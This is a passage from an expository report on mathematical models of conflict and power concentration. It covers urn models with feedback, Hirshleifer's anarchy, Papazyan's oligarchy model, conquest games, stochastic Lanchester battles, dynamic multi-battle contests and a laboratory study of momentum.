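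Afghanistan is the hardest case for the version of the model with fixed loyalties. Atkinson and colleagues used a 2007 estimate that the Taliban had a permanent presence in 54% of the country, and assumed that everyone in that territory supported them. The stalemate would then last unless the government's home ratio fell below 1.17 or the Taliban's fell below 0.85. They inferred that the government could prevent a takeover by looking after the people it already controlled, without pushing the Taliban back.

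As American forces withdrew in 2021, the Taliban captured their first provincial capital on 6 August and entered Kabul on 15 August. Many garrisons surrendered without a fight. The withdrawal may have pushed the government's home ratio below 1.17, which would be consistent with the original model. But soldiers and local leaders may instead have changed sides because they expected the Taliban to win, and then the advice was dangerous. If loyalties can shift and the two armies are equally effective at home and away, the point of balance is one half, so a government with 46% of the country is already on the losing side.

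If Afghans readily shifted their loyalty to whoever controlled them, it is hard to explain why the war had gone on for almost twenty years. The stalemate should have broken much sooner, unless foreign troops kept restoring it. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require district-level surveys of loyalty from before and during the Taliban's advance. If support shifted only after control did, including in districts where neither army had become more effective, that would be good evidence of a snowball effect.

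## How strong must the feedback be for one side to end up with everything?

In the model of civil war, the stalemate broke down once enough people were willing to follow whoever controlled them. The number required depended on how well each army fought inside and outside its own territory. Simpler models give a clearer threshold. The best understood are urn models, in which a pool of resources grows one unit at a time and each new unit goes to one side or another. No side loses what it already holds, so these models suit competition for new customers, recruits or unclaimed land better than plunder.

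The economist W. Brian Arthur used an urn model to study increasing returns, where a product becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023) illustrates his idea with electric cars. Each sale encourages a denser charging network and helps pay for better, cheaper models, which makes the next buyer more likely to choose electric. Buyers' personal tastes add randomness to the process.

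In the contest version of this, each side's chance of winning the next unit follows the ratio form with decisiveness m. Drinea, Frieze and Mitzenmacher studied this process in *Balls and Bins Models with Feedback* and found that its behaviour changes abruptly at m = 1.

### Below, at and above m = 1

The leader's share rises on average only when m is above 1, as it did for the two kingdoms when the winner took a fixed fraction of the loser's resources. But as an urn fills, each new unit can change the shares by less. In a pool of 100, one unit can move a side's share by almost a percentage point, and in a pool of 10,000 by less than a hundredth of a point.

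Below m = 1, the shares return to equality from any starting point, though the return can be extremely slow. For m between 0.5 and 1, results that Gottfried and Grosskinsky review imply that the pool has to grow 16-fold to halve a small lead in share at m = 0.75, and about 1,000-fold at m = 0.9. In this range, one side also eventually takes a permanent lead, which keeps growing in units even as that side's share falls towards one half.

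At m = 1, the process is Pólya's urn. Each side's chance of gaining the next unit equals its current share, and the shares settle at a random value. If each side starts with one unit, every final split is equally likely. If they start with 60 and 40, the leader's final share is within 10 points of 60% about 95% of the time. Starting with 3 and 2 gives the same initial shares but a much wider spread, because each gain changes the shares more when the pool is small.

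Above m = 1, one side eventually wins every new unit. Drinea and colleagues proved that the winner gets all but a negligible fraction of the units, according to *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* (Oliveira, 2018). Khanin and Khanin, modelling the growth of neurons, proved that the loser gets only a finite number, however long the process runs.

The proof gives each side its own clock. A side with k units waits a random time, averaging 1/k^m, for its next one. The order in which units arrive then has the same probabilities as in the urn. At m = 2, a side that starts with one unit has average waits of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to about 1.64, so it would collect infinitely many units in a finite time. The probability that both sides do so at the same moment is zero, and when the first one does, the other still has a finite number. At m = 1, the average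 waits are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Their sum grows without limit, so neither side collects infinitely many units in a finite time, and both keep winning units for ever.

The same test works for rules other than the ratio form. If a side with k units has weight F(k) in the draw, a monopoly of this kind is certain when the sum of 1/F(k) is finite and impossible when it is infinite. *Fixation of leadership in non-Markovian growth processes* (2024) extends the model to feedback that is itself random, and the probability of monopoly is still either zero or one. When the rule makes monopoly certain, which side gets it depends on luck and the starting position.

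Gottfried and Grosskinsky also describe a narrow zone between the regimes, where feedback is slightly stronger than proportional but too weak to pass the test. One side's share then approaches 100%, but its rivals still win occasional units. Among the losers, one likewise grows far larger than the others.

### How long monopoly takes

These theorems describe what happens after infinitely many units. A finite conflict can be approximated by ignoring luck and giving each side its expected share of each new unit, starting from 60 units against 40. At m = 2, the leader holds 90% of the pool once it has grown from 100 units to about 1,070, and the loser never gets more than 120. At m = 1.1, the leader reaches 90% only when the pool has about 3.6 billion units, and the loser would eventually end up with about 4 quadrillion.

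Any conflict that people could observe would therefore look much the same with a decisiveness (m) of 1.1 as with 0.9, although 1.1 leads to monopoly and 0.9 to equality. One side will take nearly everything within a realistic time only if m is well above 1 or the pool grows enormously.

Luck can delay monopoly further. Oliveira showed that the chance of the eventual loser still holding, say, 40% of a pool of n units falls in proportion to n^(1 − m). Making the pool ten times larger cuts that chance by 90% at m = 2 but by only about 20% at m = 1.1. Still, a clear leader in a large pool is hard to dislodge. A side with 52% of a large enough pool will almost certainly never fall back to 51%.

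How fast units arrive also matters. In *Time-dependent balls and bins model with positive feedback*, Sidorova (2018) let a batch of units arrive in each round and updated the odds only between rounds, so a leader's early wins couldn't improve its odds for the rest of that batch. For m above 1, one side still gets all but a negligible fraction. But if the batches grow fast enough, the others keep winning some units forever, because even a 1% chance at each unit yields about 100 units in a batch of 10,000.

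So far the sides have differed only in size. If one is also 10% more attractive, its weight in the draw becomes 1.1 times k^m. The shares then settle at 55% and 45% when m = 0.5, and at 72% and 28% when m = 0.9. At m = 1, the better side's share tends to 100%. Feedback too weak to create a monopoly between equals can therefore still turn a small difference in quality into a large difference in size. Above m = 1, the better side may lose, since an early lead can outweigh its advantage.

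The threshold of 1 also depends on the ratio form. Under the difference form, a lead of 10 units gives the same odds at 10,010 against 10,000 as at 20 against 10. A side's weight then grows exponentially with its units, and the sum of 1/F(k) is finite however weak the effect of each unit, so a growing pool would always end in monopoly. We can't say how strong the feedback has to be without knowing whether the ratio or the difference between the two sides decides the contest.

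### When rivals choose how hard to fight

The rivals in Hirshleifer's model of anarchy, unlike the sides in an urn model, choose how to divide their resources between production and fighting. Hirshleifer had a wide range of conflicts in mind, including struggles between states, gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago and fights between male elephant seals. A two-sided version shows how his two conditions for stability, low decisiveness and incomes above a survival minimum, are connected.

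Suppose two rivals contest all the resources in every round, and each ends the round with a share equal to its chance of winning. If both put the same fraction of their resources into fighting, each round raises the ratio of their resources to some power m. At m = 2, a ratio of 1.5 to 1 becomes 2.25, then 5.1, then 26. At m = 0.5, it falls to 1.22, then 1.11, then 1.05. An even split can recover from small disturbances only if m is below 1.

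If the rivals fight with different intensity, their resources settle at the ratio

R₁/R₂ = (f₁/f₂)^(m/(1 − m))

where f is the fraction that each puts into fighting. If one uses 25% and the other 20%, the more aggressive side ends up with 56% of the resources at m = 0.5, 71% at m = 0.8 and 88% at m = 0.9.

As m approaches 1, then, a little extra fighting brings a much larger share, so both sides have reason to fight harder. If each side maximises its own long-run production, given what the other does, both devote the same fraction of their resources to fighting, f = m/(2 − m), and neither gains ground. That fraction is a third at m = 0.5, two-thirds at m = 0.8 and 82% at m = 0.9.

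The survival condition can therefore fail first. If each rival needs to keep 40% of its resources for production, the balance breaks down at m = 0.75, when neither side would yet have taken everything. More rivals make matters worse. With ten rivals at m = 0.5, each puts 47% of its resources into fighting instead of 33%. Hausken modeled rivals as groups whose members may shirk, and likewise found that fewer groups can coexist when fighting is more decisive, though more can coexist when it is costlier.

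A breakdown of anarchy does not necessarily leave one side with everything. Hirshleifer thought it could lead to a more organised system such as a hierarchy, which resembles total victory, but it could also lead to "amorphy", a condition with no stable order.

### Why large societies may end up with a few rulers

In Papazyan's model, where winners consume the prize, power concentrates through the rivals' decisions about whether to keep competing.

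In each generation, several families compete for one unit of resources. Power raises a family's chance of winning, but it wears out without upkeep, and building it quickly costs more per unit than building it slowly (the costs are convex). The chance of winning follows the difference form, in which a family with power x wins with probability proportional to e^(λx). The larger λ is, the more a given gap in power matters.

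More power raises a family's chance of winning, p, at the rate λp(1 − p), which is greatest when p is one half. Two evenly matched families therefore have strong reasons to keep up with each other, and convex costs stop either from suddenly pulling far ahead. A family that has fallen far behind gains little from more power and may give up. If two families are close in power but well ahead of a third, they compete with each other and leave it behind, which produces an oligarchy.

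Equality is harder to sustain in a larger society because each of the equal families has a smaller chance, which lowers the marginal benefit of power. In one of Papazyan's simulations, λ is 4, and a family at the maximum of one unit of power has a marginal upkeep cost of 0.3. With N families at that maximum, each has a chance of 1/N, so the marginal benefit is 4(N − 1)/N², which is 1.0 for two families, 0.36 for ten and 0.28 for thirteen. At thirteen, the benefit is below the upkeep cost, so the families let their power decay. A family slightly ahead has a chance closer to one half, which gives it more reason than the others to maintain its power, and equality breaks down.

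Having more rivals changes a dictator's incentives in the opposite direction. A dictator with the maximum power and one powerless rival would win 98% of the time. Near the maximum, extra power adds so little to that chance that the dictator lets its power fall to about 0.6 units. With 19 powerless rivals, each has only about a 1% chance of winning, but together they reduce the dictator's chance to 74%, which makes holding the maximum worthwhile. None of the 19 would gain enough individually to start building up power.

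Papazyan presents this as an explanation for the "iron law of oligarchy", the sociologist Robert Michels's 1911 claim that power in large groups always ends up with a few people, and also argues that today's concentration of power will not correct itself. These are strong conclusions to draw from a model that nobody has yet fitted to data, and the result depends heavily on the prize staying the same size as the society grows.

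With a fixed prize, thirteen families compete for the same unit of resources as two. If the prize instead grew in proportion to the number of families, N, the marginal benefit at equality would be 4(N − 1)/N. This rises from 2 for two families towards 4 as N grows, always well above the upkeep cost of 0.3, so equality would remain stable at any group size. The slides for *Power Consolidation in Groups* (Papazyan, 2025) describe the result as "quite robust to economic growth", but the paper accepts that more equal regimes can survive in large societies if resources grow fast enough. Public revenue usually grows with population, so a fixed prize fits a single presidency or royal court better than it fits a whole economy.

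Patience can also reverse the result. In the main model, each player cares only about its own generation. If players are patient enough, the long-run benefits of power outweigh what they give up to build it, and the only stable outcome is for all players to hold the maximum power. Papazyan leaves coalitions for later work. This is a serious omission for a theory of dictatorship, since the 19 powerless families might overthrow the dictator by acting together.

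### When conquest continues until one ruler remains

A war of conquest can eliminate rivals. In *The Strategy of Conquest* (2021), Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch study wars in which rulers can attack their neighbours and take over what the losers held. The following example uses invented numbers to show how decisiveness affects the decision to attack.

Three kingdoms each hold a third of the world's resources, and each ruler wants to maximise expected resources. When two kingdoms fight, the winner takes everything the loser had, and the odds follow the ratio form. At m = 2, the winner of the first war has twice the resources of the remaining kingdom and an 80% chance of beating it. A ruler who starts the first war therefore has a 40% chance of ending up with the whole world, which is worth more in expectation than the third they would keep in peace. The ruler who stays out has only a 20%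 chance. Every ruler therefore does better by fighting than by waiting, and the wars continue until one ruler remains.

At m = 0.5, waiting is the better strategy. The winner of the first war still has twice the remaining kingdom's resources but only a 59% chance of beating it. Each of the first two combatants can expect about 29% of the world, less than the third it already has, while the bystander can expect 41%. No ruler wants to attack first, so the three kingdoms can remain at peace. The peace would be less secure if they started with unequal resources. If only two kingdoms were left, one with 60 units and the other with 40, the poorer one would expect about 45 units from a war and would have reason to attack.

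de Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation*, call contests "rich-rewarding" when the exponent is at least 1 and "poor-rewarding" when it is lower. The distinction also affects whom a conqueror should attack first. A ruler with 40 units who faces one neighbour with 20 and another with 40 has a 55% chance of conquering both at m = 2 by starting with the weaker, and 47% by starting with the stronger. At m = 1, the order makes no difference. At m = 0.5, it is slightly better to start with the stronger.

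Fairly small losses are enough to stop the first war. In the example with three equal kingdoms at m = 2, an attacker expects to end up worse off by starting a war if each war destroys more than about 8% of everything the two combatants hold. The calculation also assumes that rulers care only about expected resources. A ruler who values survival more than conquest might refuse a 40% chance of owning the world because it comes with a 60% chance of losing everything.

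### What total concentration depends on

The four models place the burden on different assumptions.

| Model | What the loser of a round gives up | When power concentrates | What can prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing pool | Nothing it already has | Decisiveness is above 1 | Too little time, or large batches of new units |
| Anarchy (Hirshleifer) | Part of its share of the resource base | Decisiveness is too high or incomes are too low, though no single ruler need emerge | Weak returns to fighting |
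| Power consolidation (Papazyan) | That generation's prize | Rivals are too unequal or too numerous | Patient rivals, or a prize that grows with their number |
| Conquest | Everything | Some ruler always expects to gain by attacking | Destructive wars, or low decisiveness among equals |

Making conflict more decisive has different effects in different models. In Hirshleifer's model, it upsets the balance between equals. In Papazyan's, more decisive conflict (a higher λ) allows equality to survive in larger societies, because each family has more to lose by falling behind. But if one family is already far ahead, a higher λ speeds up its rise. The models differ because Papazyan's winners don't carry their winnings into the next contest. He notes that unequal outcomes become more likely if victory itself brings power.

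How much the loser keeps can matter as much as decisiveness. When the winner of each war between the two kingdoms took a fifth of the loser's resources, leads shrank on average when m was below 1. Yet even at m = 0.5, one kingdom eventually loses almost everything if the wars never stop, though it may take hundreds of wars. Each defeat leaves a kingdom with four-fifths of what it had and a smaller chance of winning the next war. A kingdom that is level with its rival has about a one-in-500 chance of losing every war from then on, and one that is behind has a greater chance, so one of them eventually begins a losing streak that never ends.

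This cannot happen in the urn at m = 0.5, because the weaker side keeps the units it has and goes on winning new ones. A kingdom could also escape it with an income its enemy can't take, such as the steady reinforcements in Bellany's equations. Even a small income would be enough, since a kingdom that has lost nearly everything has little left to plunder and could rebuild between wars.

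## Does compounding create a sharp threshold in the chance of victory?

The three kingdoms' wars at m = 2 always left a single ruler, but which one survived depended largely on luck. A small gain in power can turn a probable loser into a near-certain winner only if the odds of victory also rise steeply with power, and how steeply they rise depends on how much the two sides stake in each round.

Suppose two sides fight over a fixed stock of N equal units, such as provinces. The loser of each round hands one unit to the winner, and they continue until one side holds all N. Unlike in an urn model, where the pool grows, each side can gain units only by taking them from the other.

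### Total victory without feedback

If a fair coin decides each round, holding more units doesn't help a side win the next one, so there is no feedback. One side still ends up with everything, because a long enough run of bad luck eventually reduces the other to zero.

A side's chance of winning equals its starting share of the units. This is the classical gambler's ruin result, which *Gambler's Ruin and the ICM* (Diaconis and Ethier, 2020) extends to several players. Each round is as likely to add a unit as to remove one, so a side's expected holding never changes. A side that starts with 60 units out of 100 must finish with either 100 or none, and those outcomes average 60 only if it wins 60% of the time. The same argument works for any total N.

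Diaconis and Ethier apply the model to the final of the 2019 World Series of Poker, when the last three players held 63%, 23% and 13% of the chips. If every hand were a fair bet, those would also be their chances of winning the tournament. The winner of such a contest takes all the chips, but the chance of winning has no sharp threshold, because each extra chip raises it by the same small amount however many the player already has.

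### Adding feedback

If each side's chance of winning a round equals its share of the units (the ratio form at m = 1), each win improves the winner's odds in the next round. Mathematicians call this process the Mabinogion urn, after a Welsh tale in which, whenever a sheep bleats, one of the other color changes to match it.

Let W(k) be the chance that a side with k units eventually takes everything. After the next round it will have either k + 1 units or k − 1, so

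W(k) = (k/N) × W(k + 1) + ((N − k)/N) × W(k − 1)

Rearranging this shows how much each additional unit is worth:

W(k + 1) − W(k) = ((N − k)/k) × (W(k) − W(k − 1))

With N = 10, the second unit adds 9 times as much to the chance of victory as the first, and the third adds 4 times as much as the second. The relative contributions of the ten units are therefore 1, 9, 36, 84, 126, 126, 84, 36, 9 and 1, which add up to 512. The first six add up to 382, so a side with six units has a 382/512 chance of winning everything, or about 75%.

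The numbers are binomial coefficients. Stenlund (2018), in *On the Mabinogion urn model*, gives the general formula:

W(k) = [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, k − 1)] / 2^(N − 1)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. This is also the chance of getting fewer than k heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. A side with 60 units out of 100 therefore wins everything as often as 99 tosses give fewer than 60 heads, which is about 98% of the time.

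The chance of victory rises most steeply in the middle. With N = 10, going from five units to six raises it by 25 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points for going from none to one. This steep section is the position threshold, expressed in terms of final victory. If each of one side's units counts for 1.5 of the other's, the steep section moves to where the stronger side holds 40% of the units, and with 50 units out of 100 that side wins about 98% of the time.

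For any other decisiveness m, we can raise each binomial coefficient to the power m and divide by the new total. At m = 0, each unit adds the same amount to the chance of victory, as with the fair coin. At m = 2 and N = 10, a side with six units wins 83% of the time. The feedback threshold in this contest is m = 0, as it was for the two kingdoms when the loser always gave up 10 units.

Feedback also makes the contest much shorter. If the sides start with 50 units each, Stenlund's formula gives an average of 147 rounds at m = 1, compared with 2,500 when a fair coin decides each round.

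### Many small stakes or a few large ones

A contest over 10 units can represent the same world as a contest over 100, with stakes ten times as large. The table shows the chance that a side with 60% of the resources ends up with all of them, for different stakes and values of m.

| Stake in each round | m = 0 (fair coin) | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, in one fight | 50% | 55% | 60% | 69% |
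| 20% of the total (N = 5) | 60% | 64% | 69% | 76% |
| 10% of the total (N = 10) | 60% | 68% | 75% | 83% |
| 1% of the total (N = 100) | 60% | 92% | 98% | 99.8% |

At m = 1, reducing the stakes from 10% to 1% helps the leader more than doubling the decisiveness and leaving the stakes at 10%. When the stakes are large, a little bad luck can erase the lead. At N = 10 and m = 1, a side with six units has a 40% chance of losing the next round and so its lead. At N = 100, a side with 60 units has to lose ten more rounds than it wins before its rival catches up, even though the odds favour it in every round until then. The chance that the rival ever catches up is about 51% at N = 10 and 4% at N = 100.

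When N is large and m is above zero, the chance of total victory for a side with share s is close to Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, where

z = (2s − 1) × √(mN)

Multiplying the number of stakes by four therefore halves the percentage lead a side needs for a given chance of victory. Holding 5,100 units out of 10,000 is about as good as holding 60 out of 100. The curve is smooth for any finite number of stakes and becomes a true jump only in the limit of infinitely many, but it can be extremely steep. Flajolet and Huillet, in *Analytic Combinatorics of the Mabinogion Urn*, calculated that a side with 60% of 10,000 units would lose with a probability of about 7 in 10^90. They also applied the model to an electorate of 60 million, in which each step converts one voter. A candidate with 49.9% support would have less than one chance in 10^50 of eventually winning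 everyone over.

A larger pool makes the curve steeper only if the stakes do not grow with it. In poker, when two players meet and one bets everything, the stakes depend on the size of their stacks. *All In* (2024) points out that multiplying all the players' stacks by the same number leaves such a game unchanged. The same is true of the two kingdoms when the winner takes a fifth of the loser's resources. Starting with 600 units against 400 gives exactly the same chances as 60 against 40.

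If a struggle between equally matched powers consists of thousands of small contests over customers or villages, a slight lead may therefore be enough to make the outcome almost certain. If three or four large battles decide it instead, the underdog has a real chance throughout, even though the winner may still take everything.

### Upsets in random battles

In the random version of Lanchester's square law, units die one at a time. If the first side has x units and the second has y, all of equal quality, the next unit to die belongs to the second side with probability x/(x + y). The larger side is therefore more likely to inflict the next loss, and each loss it inflicts improves its odds further, even though it captures nothing.

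In *Discrete Lanchester attrition models*, Hankin (2024) describes a battle between two fleets and gives the exact chance of victory for small ones. Three ships beat two 77.5% of the time, six beat four 86% of the time, and nine beat six 91% of the time. The ratio is the same in all three battles, but luck matters less when the fleets are larger.

For larger forces, Kearney and Martin (2019), in *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat*, derive an approximation. If the two sides have M and N units of equal quality, the first wins with probability Φ(θ), where

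θ = ((M² − N²)/2) / √((M³ + N³)/3)

The numerator measures the advantage in fighting strength under the square law, and the denominator measures the effect of luck. For 12 units against 10, the formula gives the larger side a 77% chance of winning, which matches the exact answer. For 60 against 40, the chance of an upset is about 0.05%. At a fixed percentage lead, the weaker side's chance falls as the forces grow, from 36% at 51 against 49 to 14% at 510 against 490 and 0.03% at 5,100 against 4,900.

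Chance also changes how many units survive an even battle. Lanchester's original equations imply that two equal armies wipe each other out. In the random version, one army gets ahead and destroys the other. Kearney and Martin's formula implies that the winner keeps about 20 units when each side starts with 50, and about 620 when each side starts with 5,000. An army that wins by luck alone can therefore still have units left for the next battle.

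### Why real battles are less predictable

Large battles have been far less predictable than the random model implies. Under Hwang's estimate of decisiveness for World War II, a side with 60 units against 40 has an 80% chance of winning. In Hankin's fleets, the larger side's chance reaches 80% somewhere between three ships against two and six against four. Real battles between thousands of men were therefore about as uncertain as the model's fights between a handful of ships. Errors in measuring combat power explain some of this discrepancy.

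Another reason is that the model treats each unit's luck as independent, so luck averages out in a large army. But fog, surprise or a bad order can affect thousands of soldiers at once. A battle that depends on a few such events resembles a contest with a few large stakes, however many soldiers take part.

Liang and Zhong (2025), in *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule*, use a model in which the randomness does grow with the armies. They apply it to the rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength. Under the square law, an attacker with three times the numbers breaks even against a defender whose units are nine times as effective. If the attacker gives up after losing 30% of its force and the defender after losing 50%, the break-even effectiveness ratio falls from 9 to 6.12. With randomness added, the attacker's chance of winning changes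 smoothly around the break-even point, and scaling up both armies does not make the change sharper.

That last result comes from how Liang and Zhong set the amount of randomness. Their derivation gives each soldier the loss rate of the entire army. If that rate were divided among the soldiers, luck would average out in large armies and the curve would steepen with size, as it does for Kearney and Martin. Large shocks that affect many soldiers at once may well be realistic, but the derivation is not evidence for them.

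The Dupuy Institute's *Tag Force Ratios* quotes the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz on the battle of Leuthen in 1757, where Frederick the Great defeated 80,000 Austrians with about 30,000 men. This would be practically impossible with equally effective troops and independent luck. Under the square law, Frederick's men would have had to be about seven times as effective as the Austrians just to make the battle even. Clausewitz thought such victories very rare, and concluded that a two-to-one advantage in numbers could outweigh the skill of the greatest commanders.

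The institute also compared the ratio of forces with the ratio of casualties in 243 battles from 1600 to 1900 and 628 engagements from 1904 to 1991. It found mostly noise in both sets. Numbers may still affect who wins, but there is little reason to trust a 99.95% forecast based on numbers alone.

### Retreat, settlement and uncertainty about power

Hankin also studied fleets that surrender as soon as they are two ships behind, instead of fighting to the end. If nine ships meet eight, the larger fleet wins 66% of the time in a fight to the finish and 76% of the time under the surrender rule. As the fleets grow, the value of a one-ship lead disappears in a fight to the finish, but under the surrender rule the leader's chance never falls below 75%. Early surrender leaves the weaker side less time to recover. If the losing fleet could sail home instead of surrendering, it would keep nearly all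 its ships, so a small lead would bring victory more often, but not a total one.

The sides may also settle. Suppose they hold 60 units and 40, m is 1, they fight over one unit at a time, and the whole war would destroy a tenth of everything. The stronger side can then expect about 88 units from fighting and the weaker side about 2. Both would do better to divide the stock 90 to 10 without a war. But the weaker side would have to give up 30 units first, after which it would have almost no chance in a later war, so it needs some reason to believe that the stronger side will not come back for the rest. (The calculation also assumes that neither side changes its effort as the gap widens.)

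Finally, the steep curve applies to a side's true share of power, which may be unknown to everyone. Suppose a side estimates that it holds 60 of 100 units, but its true share is equally likely to be 50 or 70. It would win about half the time in the first case and almost always in the second, so its overall chance is about 75%, rather than the 98% it would have if its share were known to be 60. Dividing the same resources into a million stakes would not improve its chance, because smaller stakes average out luck in the fighting but not mistakes about who is stronger.

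## How do the rivals behave once one of them is ahead?

The odds of total victory in the struggle over provinces rest on the assumption that neither side changes its effort as the gap widens, but real rivals do. A side that falls behind may fight harder, save its strength or give up, and the leader may press on or relax. These choices can produce a snowball even when victory brings no soldiers, land or money. They can also settle a conflict long before one side has lost everything by force.

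### A best-of-three contest, solved backwards

Suppose two equal rivals fight up to three battles, and the first to win two takes a prize worth 100. Before each battle, each side decides how much to spend on it. The odds follow the ratio form at m = 1, so a side that spends twice as much as its rival wins two-thirds of the time. Winning a battle brings nothing except progress towards the prize.

In *Dynamic Contests*, Konrad (2010) solves contests like this one by working backward from the last battle. If each side has won once, the third battle decides the contest. Each side then does best by spending 25, which leaves it an expected gain of 25 (half the prize of 100, minus the 25 spent).

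If the leader wins the second battle, it gets 100. If it loses, it goes on to a third battle, which is worth 25 to either side, so winning the second battle is worth 75 more to the leader than losing it. The laggard gets nothing if it loses and reaches the third battle if it wins, so winning is worth 25 more to it than losing. With those stakes, the leader spends about 14 and the laggard about 5, which gives the leader a 75% chance of winning the second battle.

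Economists call this the discouragement effect. The rival that is behind holds back because winning would only lead to another hard-fought battle on equal terms. In this example, the winner of the first battle takes the prize 87.5% of the time, compared with 75% if a fair coin decided every battle.

The effect is stronger when the bigger spender is more likely to win each battle. If the bigger spender is certain to win, two rivals who are level going into the third and last battle together spend, on average, as much as the prize is worth. Reaching that battle is then worth nothing, so the rival who lost the first battle doesn't fight the second. Both rivals therefore spend as much on the first battle as they would if it were the only one.

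Konrad notes that the effect is weaker if each battle also brings its own reward. A tennis player may prefer to lose a final by three sets to two rather than three sets to none. An army with little hope of winning a war may still have good reason to defend a town worth holding for its own sake.

### Races and tugs-of-war

Longer contests show much the same pattern. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) modelled a race in which progress depends partly on luck. The leader tries harder than the follower, and both try harder as the gap narrows. In *Dynamic R&D Competition*, Grossman and Shapiro (1987) found the same in a two-stage patent race between two firms. *To Fight or to Give Up?* finds that when a contest has a fixed deadline, effort is high while the players are level and collapses quickly when one takes the lead. A larger prize therefore does not necessarily increase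 total effort.

In an earlier model without luck, *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) found that the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Otherwise, the rival affects the winner's behaviour only in the first stage.

In a tug-of-war, unlike a race, where the loser's victories still count at the end, each victory cancels one of the rival's, as when two sides capture provinces from each other. Suppose there are four provinces, a side must hold all four to win the prize, and provinces add nothing to fighting strength. If a fair coin decided each round, a side with three provinces would have a 75% chance of winning the prize. If the rivals choose their spending at m = 1, that side has an 81% chance of winning the next round and a 91% chance of winning the prize. This positive feedback comes entirely from the rivals' expectations.

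Deng, Fu and colleagues proved in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) that a large enough lead makes victory in a tug-of-war almost certain, even if the leader still needs many more wins. The trailing side gives up early, and the leader can then win with little further spending. The two sides' total spending therefore stays below the value of the prize by at least a fixed fraction, however long the contest could last.

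The laggard keeps fighting if the leader could easily lose its lead. Deng and colleagues show this with a contest in which the prize goes to the first side to win a certain number of battles in a row, so one defeat wipes out the leader's progress. If the required run is very long, a side that has won its last five battles still has only about an even chance of taking the prize, and total spending comes close to the prize's full value. The same happens in a tug-of-war that random shocks sometimes reset.

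Whether laggards give up depends partly on what the lead consists of. An army usually loses captured provinces one at a time, whereas a new invention can make a technological lead worthless all at once. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* argues that a follower stays in the race only if it has some hope of becoming the favourite. Without that hope, it drops out even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's.

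### Fighting over the first win

If an early victory makes later victories easier, both sides have more reason to fight for it. *Motivating over Time* (Clark, Nilssen and Sand, 2012) studies two contests in a row, each with its own prize, in which the winner of the first has lower costs in the second. Suppose each prize is worth 100, the odds follow the ratio form at m = 1, and winning the first contest halves the winner's costs. Each side then spends 33 on the first contest, compared with 25 if the contests were unconnected, and its expected profit over both contests falls from 50 to 44.

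Both sides spend 22 in the second contest, but the winner of the first wins two-thirds of the time because its money buys twice as much effort. Both spend less than they would in an equal contest, but by the same amount, so the leader's advantage comes only from its lower costs. In the best-of-three contest, the trailing side cut its spending much more than the leader did because it had less to gain from the next battle. A rival that has become less efficient may therefore keep spending as much as the leader, while one that is far from final victory spends less.

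Clark and colleagues also considered rivals that are unequal from the start. As the reward for an early win grows, a side that begins slightly behind increases its total effort, because it can still overturn the disadvantage, while a side that begins far behind reduces its effort. With more than two equal players, this reward shifts effort towards the first contest, since only one player can gain it.

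Fighting also moves to the early rounds when the first winner's gains are easier to defend. *Conflict in the Shadow of Conflict* (Bang and Kim, 2016) models two sides that fight over a prize, after which the loser gets one chance to take it from the winner. How safe the prize is then depends on θ, the effectiveness of attacking weapons relative to defending ones. The table applies the paper's formulas to a prize of 100 at m = 1.

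| Effectiveness of attack relative to defence (θ) | Chance that the first winner keeps the prize | Each side's spending on the first battle | Each side's spending on the second battle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 25 |
| 1/3 | 75% | 12.5 | 18.75 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 20.5 | 8.3 |
| 0 | 100% | 25 | 0 |

Calm after one intense struggle may mean that the first victory was secure, rather than that the rivals have lost interest in the prize. The most dangerous time may come before anyone is ahead, if both sides expect the first gains to compound.

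An army can spend more on an early victory than the victory is worth. By Bang and Kim's formulas, winning the first battle is worth 50 when θ is 1/3, and each side spends 12.5 on it. When θ is 0.9, winning is worth only about 5, so an army that spent 12.5 would end up worse off even if it won.

*Conflicts with Momentum* (2022) examines this problem in a two-stage war, in which the side that takes a fort has an advantage in the battle for a city. It concludes that such costly victories are more common when the sides have to fight for an advantage than when one side has it from the start. Bang and Kim's model shows why. At θ = 1/3, each side can expect a profit of 18.75, compared with 25 if there were no advantage to fight over. If a coin toss decided who first held the prize, each could expect 31.25, because neither would have spent anything on the first battle. A side that could get 20 by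 staying out would therefore join a contest with no advantage to fight over, but not the one with the fort. The losses arise even when both sides understand the situation perfectly.

### Does early success breed later success?

These models are hard to test on past conflicts because the winner of the first round is often the stronger side anyway. Descamps, Ke and Page (2022), in *How success breeds success*, avoided this problem in a laboratory experiment with 438 students in Australia. They paired students of similar ability, who competed for $20 in a best-of-three contest. In each ten-minute round, the students typed strings of 20 characters backwards. Students could stop at any time, and each second of work cost them half a cent.

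A computer drew the winner of each round, and each student's chance of winning equalled their share of the strings the pair had completed. Descamps and colleagues compared winners and losers who had the same chance, so they could separate the effect of winning from the effect of being better at the task. A first-round win raised a student's chance of winning the second round by 20 percentage points. Winners worked almost two minutes longer and typed faster.

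To find out why, Descamps and colleagues changed what a first-round win meant. In one version, a simulated die decided the first round, so the winner was ahead but had learned nothing about who was better. In another, the die decided the third round. Neither student had to work in that round, so the leader and the laggard had the same amount to gain from winning the second. A final version also revealed both students' first-round performances, so they could learn nothing more from the result itself.

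| What the first-round winner gained | Effect on the chance of winning round two | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A strategic advantage and information about relative strength | 20 points | 9 to 30 |
| A strategic advantage only | 5 points | −2 to 11 |
| Information only | 8 points | 3 to 13 |
| Neither | 4 points | −4 to 12 |

Descamps and colleagues concluded that winners did better because they came to believe they were stronger, and found no clear sign of the strategic effect. Students' estimates of how likely they were to outperform their opponent in the next round, collected at one of the two universities, support this. Winning raised that estimate by 19 points in the full contest and 13 points in the information-only version, but not when the students already knew both performances.

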